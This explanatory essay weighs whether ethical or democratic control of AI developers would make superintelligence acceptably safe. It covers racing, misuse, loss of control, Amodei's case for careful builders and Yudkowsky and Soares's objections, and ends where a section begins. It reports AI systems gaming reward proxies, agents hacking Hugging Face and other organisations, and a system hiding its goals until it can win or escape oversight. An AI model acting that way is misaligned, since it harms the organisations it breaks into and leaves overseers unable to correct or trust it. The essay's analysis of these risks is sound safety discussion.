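# Would good or democratic decision-makers make superintelligence safe enough?

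## What the question asks

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, but a growing number of companies say they intend to. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, found this goal both at companies that exist mainly to pursue it and at established ones such as Meta and Alibaba. A nearer milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as the most competent people at most cognitive work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think superintelligence may follow AGI quickly and end up "perhaps as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice". This would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little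 or no human involvement, so the speed of human researchers no longer limits progress. Sceptics doubt that progress would be so fast, and Rendall and colleagues grant that this is uncertain.

Such a system could do enormous good. It could also bring existential risk, which is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A dictatorship that can never fall would be such a loss, and so would a world in which people survive but have no say over what happens to them.

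Some people hope that this danger would become acceptably small if AI development were controlled by ethical company leaders, democratic states, or publics acting through their institutions. An ethically motivated decision-maker here means someone with power over AI development who gives the good of everyone affected more weight than profit, status or power. Whether the hope is sound depends partly on how superintelligence could go wrong, because good motives reduce some dangers much more than others.

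### Three routes to catastrophe

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Developers train modern systems, in part by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing goals into them line by line. Rendall and colleagues describe two weaknesses in this method. First, the reward is only a proxy for what the trainer wants, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect it. Second, many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training, so the trainer learns what the system does but not why, and may discover only after release that its goal is not the intended one. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

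*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) separates the technical question of how to align a system from the ethical question of which values to give it. In this usage, a system can be aligned without being good, since one perfectly aligned with a tyrant does what the tyrant wants.

**Loss of control** is the route that follows most directly from failed alignment. An AI system acts against human wishes in a way that people can no longer correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs an international panel of experts on the subject. The definition in Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, covers systems that operate outside anyone's control where "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses that wording and adds that even an irreversible loss need not end in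 extinction and might leave humanity alive but wholly marginal.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, treat alignment with the developer as sufficient for control but not necessary, because strong enough safety measures might keep a misaligned system under control. They also distinguish active loss of control, in which the system works around human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another, out of trust or under competitive pressure, until nobody can follow what the machines are deciding. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control even without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts enough of what they depend on.

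The builder's motives affect this only indirectly. A conscientious developer may test for longer and stop when a test goes badly, but its kindness does not transfer to the machine. Kindness may not help at all against passive loss of control, because trust is one of its causes.

**Misuse** is people deliberately using a working AI system to do great harm or seize power. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, an explainer on the web forum LessWrong, compares misuse to an arsonist burning down a village, and unintended harm to a cooking fire that accidentally spreads and burns down a city.

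Definitions of misuse differ on whether they include harm by the developer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from the AI company Google DeepMind, reserves the word for a user who causes harm against the developer's intent. That is a natural definition for a developer to adopt, but it leaves out developers who misuse their own systems. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung focus on that case. They argue that whoever holds a monopoly, or nearly one, on an obedient superhuman system could take control of everyone else, and they doubt that any human can be trusted with so much power. They also point out that misuse on this scale requires alignment to have succeeded at least in part, because the system has to follow instructions. They allow that some alignment methods might not make catastrophic misuse easier, but argue that many current ones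 plausibly do.

The physicist Michael Nielsen objects to the attention that rebellious machines receive. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he locates the fundamental danger in the power that superintelligence would confer, and thinks many people mistakenly dismiss existential risk because they find a machine revolt implausible. If he is right, motives matter a great deal. Safety depends almost entirely on the builder's motives when the builder is the potential misuser. Those motives also affect the risk of misuse by outsiders, because they influence whether the builder will pay for security and turn customers away.

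A **race** is competition in which each developer gains by being first and safety work costs time. It is dangerous mainly because it makes both loss of control and misuse more likely. Rendall and colleagues assume that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A race then shortens the time available for alignment work, draws money and people away from it, and encourages secrecy. Shah and colleagues class harms of this sort as structural risks, meaning harms that changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented.

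In a race, good motives can also work against safety. If a developer cares about humanity and believes that its rival does not, it has a reason to hurry that a merely greedy developer lacks.

### What "good" and "democratic" can mean

People who call a decision-maker good may mean that the person has kind motives, sound judgement or technical competence, and someone can have one of these without the others. A founder might sincerely want the best for everyone but have poor judgement, and be certain that his system is safe because his colleagues are decent people. A cautious minister might have good motives and sound judgement but be unable to tell a sound safety argument from a bad one. A gifted engineer might see exactly what is wrong with a system and release it anyway for the money.

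Goodwill is a poor substitute for judgement. Rendall and colleagues expect that even developers who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe, and a sincere mistake about safety does as much damage as a cynical one. Competence also depends partly on what a field knows. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that Chernobyl's operators neglected careful manuals for a reactor that physicists understood, while AI engineers have no such manuals. The comparison is polemical, but whatever one thinks of today's engineers, choosing better-intentioned people from a field will not get something done if nobody in the field knows how to do it.

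"Democratic" is an even looser term. Sometimes it means only that a company is based in a democracy. Amadori and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that AI companies in the United States and other democracies must have better models than China's. Such a company answers to its country's courts and tax office, but voters haven't decided what it should build.

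A government project is democratic in another way, since elected officials direct it. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The United States was a democracy, but it kept the Manhattan Project secret from nearly everyone in the country. Rendall and colleagues warn that racing would hinder public debate and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home.

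Binding public regulation lets companies build superintelligence but sets conditions on how they do it. The nearest example is the European Union's AI Act. Uuk and colleagues note that its Code of Practice lists loss of control among four systemic risks that require assessment. Public input into a model's values is a more modest arrangement, in which a developer asks citizens what rules its system should follow and trains the system accordingly. This helps decide which values a system should have, but it doesn't show that the training worked, and the developer can disregard the answers unless a law says otherwise.

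Democratic control means that bodies accountable to the public make binding decisions about AI. Regulation can meet this standard, and so can a government project if the legislature can inspect and stop it. Being located in a democracy is not enough, nor is holding a consultation that the company can ignore.

### One good developer, or all of them

Versions of this hope also differ in who has to be good, which may be one developer among many, all developers, one government, or all governments. We could know that superintelligence would be safe if everybody were careful and still know very little about what would happen if only one company were.

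Suppose, with invented figures, that there are five frontier developers, meaning companies or state projects that train the most capable models. Each has an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing a system that nobody can stop, and one such system is enough to ruin everyone. Good leadership cuts a developer's chance to 2 per cent. The risk to the world is then as follows.

| Who is good | Chance of catastrophe |
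|---|---|
| Nobody | 41% |
| One developer | 36% |
| One government, which holds three of the five developers to the good standard | 24% |
| All five developers, or all governments holding them to that standard | just under 10% |

The good developer is now five times safer, but the overall risk to the world has barely fallen. Rendall and colleagues describe the underlying problem as the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of several actors can take a fateful step alone, so the least cautious may settle the outcome. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes were presumably nowhere near the frontier, so the number exaggerates the difficulty, but it does suggest how hard it would be to meet a condition that applies to all developers.

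The arithmetic understates what a good developer could do, because it covers only the safety of the company's own system. A careful company with a long lead might also share its safety methods or use its position to restrain the others. It also understates what good governments could do, since they could agree to forbid a dangerous project altogether. The last row gives the same figure for good developers and good governments, but the governments' position is more secure, because a law would bind a sixth company that opened next year as well as today's five, who would otherwise be acting voluntarily.

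### How far the risk would fall, and whether that is enough

Whether good decision-makers would make superintelligence safe enough depends on how much they would reduce the risk and whether the remaining risk would be low enough to accept. The first question is about cause and effect, and the second is about values.

An exercise from Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, helps with the causal part. He asks readers for four probabilities. A is the probability that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman AI. B is the probability that, given such systems, someone on Earth deliberately orders one to do something catastrophic. C is the probability that someone, again given such systems, instructs one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is the probability that existing defences protect us even so. The risk is then roughly

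A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D).

The bracket gives the chance that malice, mishap or both occur, assuming they are independent. If B and C are each one half, to take an illustrative case, the bracket equals 0.75. Removing all malice from the world would make B zero and lower the bracket to 0.5, which would cut the total risk by a third if A and D stayed the same. To reduce the risk further, good people would have to lower C, which requires competence, or raise D. Bengio's wording is "someone on Earth", so one virtuous company hardly changes B.

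The formula does not determine what level of risk is acceptable. A person could welcome a cut in the probability of catastrophe from 30 per cent to 3 per cent and still refuse to build superintelligence at 3 per cent, or even at 0.3 per cent. Experts' estimates of this probability differ widely, so two people may disagree about the starting risk, how far it would fall, or the highest acceptable risk, and may mistake one of these disagreements for another.

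Three answers recur in the debate. Some people argue that careful people should build superintelligence first, because somebody will build it and a careful leader can use part of its lead to work on safety. Others reply that it hardly matters who builds it, however good their intentions, while nobody knows how to make such a system do what its makers want. A third group argues that the public must control the builders, because private groups should not take such a large risk on everyone's behalf and cannot be relied on to take it carefully.

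One person can hold parts of several of these positions. Bengio, for example, wants people of high ethical standards, trained in rigorous procedures, to handle the first vastly superior system, with a committee rather than one person deciding what to ask of it. He also finds little reassurance in more than a decade of alignment research. He believes the safest course is to give control of the most powerful systems to international organisations that serve no single company or country.

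## The case for having careful people build it first

Some of the people who build advanced AI believe that it could end in catastrophe. They justify the work with an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence, whatever any one developer decides.
2. Developers differ in how careful they are, and their care changes the odds of catastrophe.
3. A developer at the front can spend part of its lead on safety, set norms that others copy, show lawmakers what is coming and refuse to help people misuse its systems. A developer far behind can do much less of this.
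4. Careful people should therefore be at the front.

Someone who wishes that nobody would build superintelligence can still accept this argument and prefer a conscientious builder to a reckless one, just as an opponent of a war can hope that decent officers will command it. But the argument is about who should build superintelligence, so it is persuasive only if someone is going to build it.

### The company version

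OpenAI's founders reasoned this way in 2015. In a May email to Elon Musk, later released in litigation, Sam Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If no one could, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The founding announcement that December described a non-profit research company with no need to earn a return. The founders wrote that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

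Anthropic's founders made the same move in 2021, this time trying to improve on OpenAI, where all seven had worked. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, they left because they wanted a company that put safety first from the start, and they believed that leading on safety meant building advanced models as well as writing about them.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train their systems, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed. He concluded that a company that did these things well could make the whole industry less risky than it would be if the company did not exist.

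Amodei calls the mechanism a "race to the top", and it works mostly through imitation. Rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Talented people prefer to work for a responsible company, so rivals have to become more responsible to hire them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He denies that the phrase means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

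He also admits that a leading company has more influence on the others but speeds up the whole field. Anthropic faced this problem early. TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* reports that Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway.

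### Amodei's case against a halt

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls it "fundamentally untenable" to stop building powerful AI, which is the obvious alternative to building it carefully if superintelligence might kill everyone. He argues that the recipe is so simple that if one company stopped, others would get there nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to persuade them to stop, because AI is worth so much and nobody could enforce an agreement. He thinks a slight slowdown is the most anyone could achieve.

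In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei went from asking for transparency rules to asking for binding ones. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wanted to slow all frontier AI development, because AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors and because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. He still distinguishes pacing from halting, since companies would go on training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would check that they had.

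On 30 November, in the second part of that essay, he argued that stopping or pausing is both infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, it would stop.

Fear of authoritarian states is a reason against a halt by the United States or the democracies alone, but not against one that China joined and others could check. However, NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* notes Amodei's worry that authoritarian governments might secretly break such an agreement. To reject even a halt that everyone kept, he has to rely on the benefits and on his belief that superintelligence can be built safely. The belief matters more, since few people would want the benefits at a high risk of extinction.

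In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry closely, complains that Amodei gives no reason to think that Anthropic can build superintelligence safely, or that Amodei would notice if it couldn't. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say outright whether he would want an indefinite pause that bound everyone.

The promise to stop also fits awkwardly with the rest of the argument. If Anthropic concluded that nobody could build superintelligence safely, but others were going to build it anyway, quitting would leave the field to less careful people. Anthropic's reason for joining the race would then be a reason to stay. Stopping makes sense mainly as a warning, in the hope that seeing a leading company give up a fortune would frighten governments into stopping the others. That might well work, but anyone who expects it to can't be fully confident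 that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does.

### The state version

When the competitors are countries instead of companies, the argument is about who would rule. The best-known version is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He also argued that a lead matters for safety, because only a country comfortably ahead of its rival can slow down when alignment proves difficult.

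In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the chip supply, keep chips from adversaries, gain a clear lead, and then offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined them. His January 2026 essay presents the same plan in terms of safety. Chip restrictions would hold autocracies back by a few years, which democracies could spend building more carefully. A common legal framework would govern competition between companies inside the democracies.

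He does not assume democracies are harmless. His list of the actors most likely to seize power with AI puts the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with strong AI industries second, and it also includes AI companies. He compares democracies to an immune system, which people need but which sometimes attacks the body. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarizes the limit he proposes, which is that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Any government could agree to that limit, but it would be hard to hold one to it.

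*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) distinguishes the claim that racing serves a country's own interest from the claim that the country morally ought to race. The moral claim needs the extra premise that the country's victory would be much better for the world than a rival's. Someone from outside the United States and China could reasonably ask for more evidence that an American victory would be much better, even though an American might find it obvious.

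### Will somebody build it anyway?

Anthropic held back the first Claude, and the chatbot boom happened anyway. This supports the premise that someone will build superintelligence. But it only shows what happened when one small company waited. It is weak evidence about what a law would do, and weaker still about a treaty, because no group of governments has yet tried to enforce a halt.

The premise that somebody will build superintelligence also becomes truer as people act on it. Anyone who says it is partly predicting the behaviour of other people who say the same thing. Altman helped start OpenAI because he wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders then wanted an alternative to OpenAI. Each company was a reasonable response to the ones before it, but it also gave everyone else another competitor to worry about.

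Current politics gives the premise some support. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto recounts how governments responded to Amodei's September proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. These responses make a joint halt soon look unlikely. But the two countries have also begun to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

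Much of this case depends on whether China is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument that it is, and try to show that racing is a mistake even so. They think no race to AGI is under way, although the rhetoric has moved in that direction and some people believe one has started. They count a country as racing only if its AI policy is driven mainly by the aim of getting AGI before others. Having strong AI companies does not by itself mean that China is racing. Alibaba has named superintelligence as a goal, but we can't infer from a company's ambition what the state will fund or what risks it will take.

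Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If that is right, China is close enough to race. The small gap doesn't settle whether it intends to either, because a country could stay that close by following the leader without planning to overtake.

### Who counts as careful

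Some developers are more careful than others. In his January essay, Amodei points to companies that have been negligent about the sexualisation of children in their models, and doubts that they would handle greater dangers better. Care also costs money. Anthropic runs filters that block help with biological weapons, and for some models these account for close to 5 per cent of the total cost of answering users, which a competitor could save by leaving the filters out.

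It is harder to say whether the difference is large enough. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* lists hacking incidents in 2026 that involved models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Amodei considers the incidents outside OpenAI less severe, and he may be right, but even Anthropic, the most safety-minded of these companies, found in its own review that Claude had broken into three organisations.

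Each company currently decides for itself whether it is the careful one. The Week's *Anthropic*, a digest of press commentary, quotes a former employee who told *The Washington Post* that many staff think it "responsible" for the firm to acquire more power, because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. They may be sincere, but so were OpenAI's founders, and Anthropic's founders still concluded that they had to leave OpenAI. The argument that careful people should build superintelligence first will persuade everyone who thinks they are careful, including some who are mistaken about that.

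### What a lead can buy

A lead is useful for safety only if it is long enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment. He estimates that America's lead over China is usually shorter than that, and that the leading American companies are only a few months apart. Pausing for safety work also uses up the lead, so a developer that is nine months ahead and pauses for nine months will end up level with its rival.

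Amodei proposes lengthening the lead and having the leaders slow down together. He wants to limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and better protect models from theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If companies in the democracies also agreed to a common pace, none would fall behind another by being careful.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks this falls far short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have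 the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing. So Lifland also wants the more careful side to stay ahead, but only as a last resort.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much alignment research can achieve in a short time. People who favour speed have long argued that this research needs powerful models, both to study and eventually to do the research, so slowing down AI also slows down the work that would make it safe. Amodei used to find this persuasive. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have been nearly useless, like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. But he regards today's models as an almost endless source of insight, so he now sees value in having more time to study them. Lifland agrees that more time would be valuable but thinks a year or two will not be enough, even with AI systems helping.

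There is some evidence that a leader can also set norms. Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards, and TIME reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and that Altman then promised the same for OpenAI. Mowshowitz praises both commitments but says that neither company has given the full access it promised. Amodei is the only source for the story about recruits, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

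His larger complaint is that Anthropic leads rivals to copy its pursuit of superintelligence as well as its safety practices, which he considers badly inadequate. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, so Anthropic could perhaps do much of the good from second place.

In the earlier invented example, five developers each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which made the total risk 41 per cent. If a sixth, very careful developer joins with a chance of only 2 per cent, the total could go either way. It falls to 35 per cent if the newcomer's example brings each of the others down to 8 per cent, but rises to 48 per cent if the extra competition pushes each of them up to 12 per cent. The newcomer behaves the same way in both cases, so whether its founders were right to start the company depends almost entirely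 on what they caused other people to do.

### What racing costs the racer

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is bad even for the country that is likely to win. They reconstruct the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. In the table below, the first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's. Only the ranking of each country's payoffs matters.

| | B holds back | B races |
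|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A is better off racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that these payoffs leave out most of the harm racing could do. They list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as something at least as bad as 100 million deaths. A misaligned AGI could take over, people could misuse an aligned one, humans could gradually surrender decisions to machines, a country could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI, and rapid disruption could wear down one social system after another until they collapsed. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so a sceptic who dismisses one still has to deal with the others. If each had a 5 per cent chance of happening, independently of the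 rest, the combined risk would be about 23 per cent, and ruling out any one of them would only reduce it to about 19 per cent.

Including the risks of racing in the payoffs can change which choice is better. Suppose a country that races alone now gets 2, because it has taken a large risk to win, and each country gets 1 if both race. Racing is then better only if the other side also races. With these illustrative numbers, A should hold back whenever it thinks the chance of B racing is below one half. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible. They also point out that each side can influence the other through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence. Announcing a race influences the rival too, by making it more likely to race.

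In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung named three dangers of racing: a rival may overtake the country that races, the race may lead to war, and the winner may lose control of what it builds. The danger of war is a particular problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because a prize large enough to justify a race would probably also be large enough to justify an attack. If superintelligence would give its owner the power to dominate everyone else, a country that is falling behind has a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes. If it would not, war is less likely, but coming second is also much less terrible because the losers could catch up.

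It is less clear how far this applies to Amodei. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count him among the industry leaders who advocate racing, and he does want to slow down China, one of the two priorities they attribute to a racing country. But the other is avoiding any restraint on its own progress, and in 2026 he asked for legal limits on his own industry and delayed the training of Anthropic's next model. Their description therefore fits him less well than when they wrote it. Their objections apply fully to a government that treats safety rules as a handicap, but less to a coalition that uses its lead to slow down. Even that coalition has to convince Beijing that it won't use superintelligence to dominate China, or China will still have a reason to attack.

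### Safer than the alternative

Amodei says that Anthropic makes the world safer than it would be without Anthropic, and that the right choices can make the risks from AI "very small". The argument for putting careful people in the lead supports only the first claim, because a careful developer could greatly reduce the danger and still leave it too high.

In a 2022 internal memo, Amodei reportedly put the chance that developing AGI would destroy or permanently halt human progress at 20 to 30 per cent. The Greek news site Madata, in *Το άδηλο μέλλον της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης και οι προειδοποιήσεις των δημιουργών της*, cites a *Washington Post* report on the memo, which appeared in court documents. This is a second-hand account of an old estimate, and in January 2026 he called humanity's odds good. Still, a person could believe the 2022 figure and build AI with a clear conscience if he was convinced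 that the risk would be higher without him. Someone who thinks governments could agree on a halt and enforce it would compare that figure with the much lower risk under a halt, and would want him to stop.

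## The case that good intentions cannot make up for missing knowledge

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it makes almost no difference whether careful or careless people build superintelligence first. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques". Their claim is about what people know now, and it leaves open that a much more mature science could succeed.

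In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the book's online supplement, they reject the idea that good people should get there first. An AI system's preferences, they write, "aren’t sneezed onto it by whoever’s standing closest". Their argument runs as follows:

1. Present methods do not let developers choose what an AI system will want.
2. A first failure with a superintelligence would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it and try again.
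3. Nobody has the science needed to succeed at the first attempt.
4. So anyone who builds a superintelligence soon will get one with goals that nobody chose, however good the builder's intentions.

To conclude that humanity would go extinct, they must also assume that such a system would have little use for people and could overpower them. The journalist Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts that the system would necessarily win. For example, AI companies and biological laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could watch a more powerful system for signs of malice. A careful builder would be more likely to pay for these defences, so the builder's character might matter even if the numbered premises are true.

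### Choosing what a system wants

To train a language model, engineers adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well. They can look at the numbers but can't tell from them what the model will do in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour. They think that training a system to succeed makes it want things, in the same unemotional sense that a chess program wants to win when it defends its pieces and lays traps.

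They expect these wants to diverge from the developer's intentions once the system has new options. Evolution gave our ancestors appetites that led them to healthy food on the savannah, but the same appetites now lead us to eat Oreos. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* gives the example of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company. Musk wanted Grok to seek the truth, but it called itself "MechaHitler" after the company told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Musk later complained that the problem lay deeper than its instructions. One chatbot is weak evidence about superintelligence, but Musk failed to get the behavior he wanted even though he owned the company and knew what he wanted.

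Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily correct the error. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* that a system that could rewrite itself would fix what it saw as flaws, but it might not see its unintended goals as flaws.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, thinks their comparison with evolution is weak. In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, he points out that most people still want children and generally prefer their own to those of a genetically superior sperm donor, so evolution's "objective" has survived an enormous change of circumstances fairly well. Kraus adds that no engineer supervised evolution or stopped it now and then to run clever tests and make changes.

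Clymer also thinks that alignment comes in degrees and that developers can start with a modest amount. He imagines a "god emperor test", which a system passes if, given absolute power, it would leave democratic institutions in charge. He thinks most humans would fail, and recalls a seemingly kind college friend who said that, given the chance, he would kill everyone and replace them with matter designed to experience as much pleasure as possible. But developers could begin with a system that follows instructions on research tasks similar to those it trained on, even if it would fail the test.

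Yudkowsky and Soares accept that today's systems usually seem helpful, but they deny that this is much evidence of how a system will behave after it has matured, invented new technology and created new options for itself. The evidence from evolution is mixed, since people still want children but also use contraception to have fewer of them. That might reassure someone who wants a fairly loyal research assistant, but it shouldn't reassure someone who plans to give a system unchecked power.

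### One attempt

Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone if it had the chance. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into the time before a system could kill us all and the time after. Developers have to do all their testing in the first period, on methods that have to work in the second. This is like testing whether your colleague Bob would make a good dictator by giving him pretend powers over a town. Bob knows the townspeople can still overpower him, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he would do if he had an army.

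Developers could try to fool a system into thinking it had a chance to take over. But a system that mistakes fake weapons for real ones is less capable than the one they are worried about. Steven Adler's review of the book discusses its comparison with space probes, which engineers can test only in approximate conditions before they enter the atmosphere of Mars.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, replies in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the discussion below it that there will be many Bobs, AI systems that do the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager, with each generation a little more capable than the last. Any with bad intentions would have to hide them perfectly for years while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak expects increasingly large failures well before one could kill everyone. If disaster came anyway, he thinks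 it would be because people had many chances to prevent it and failed each time.

Yudkowsky answers that even if progress is gradual, at some point failures will start to kill the people observing them, and developers' methods still have to work after that change. Other commenters add that the incentives change too, because a system that expects to lose has a reason to behave well until it expects to win. Barak thinks it unlikely that one generation of systems would hold back until a later one could act.

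Clara Collier, who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *More Was Possible*, argues in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's story makes sense only if the first dangerous system differs radically from earlier ones. In a single night, the system in the story gains the ability and the desire to escape. Yudkowsky and Soares believe their argument doesn't depend on such a jump. They are right that even slow progress leaves one step untested, but that step may still be quite likely to succeed, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia, an example given by a commenter under Barak's post.

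Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Newtonian mechanics, which made very accurate predictions for centuries but fails at speeds close to that of light. Before Einstein, the main warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. The example shows that a very successful theory can fail in new conditions, but not how often this happens, and their argument depends on failure being very likely.

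The builder's character matters much more if Barak is right that failures will show up in the world before they are fatal. A conscientious developer could then stop and learn from failures that a careless one would explain away. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits his prediction, although it also fits the claim that developers don't get the behaviour they want.

### Chernobyl and the missing science

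Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI engineers with Chernobyl's operators, who had a manual but neglected it. The comparison is useful because it separates negligence from ignorance. Better people could have prevented an accident caused by negligence, but even they can't follow a manual for superintelligence, because nobody knows how to write one.

It is less fair to the operators. In 1992 an international advisory group on nuclear safety revised its account of the accident and put more of the blame on the reactor's design. Inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. Soviet specialists had known this before the accident, but nobody had properly warned the operators. So the operators were partly ignorant too, and a more honest institution would have told them what the specialists knew. Such honesty would help with AI only where someone has the knowledge and is keeping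 it from the people who need it.

Another accident shows more clearly what it is like to work without a mature theory. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe OceanGate, a company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. When critics said the hull would fail, the company answered that sensors were monitoring it. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency, and the submersible imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

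Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that warnings are of little use to people who don't know how to read them. But character mattered at OceanGate. In 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, refused to authorise manned tests until someone had scanned the hull for flaws, and the company fired him. He didn't need a complete theory of carbon fibre to see that he shouldn't put people inside. If the company had listened to him, it might still not have known how to build a safe hull, but it could have kept its passengers on land.

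They also doubt that having many alignment plans makes success more likely. An alchemist in 1100 could have chosen among half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, and all would have failed for the same reason. Kraus warns that such historical analogies can mislead, especially about a technology without a clear precedent. Alchemists also had no prospect of building something that could do chemistry for them, whereas AI developers hope their systems will soon do alignment research.

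### Letting AI do the research

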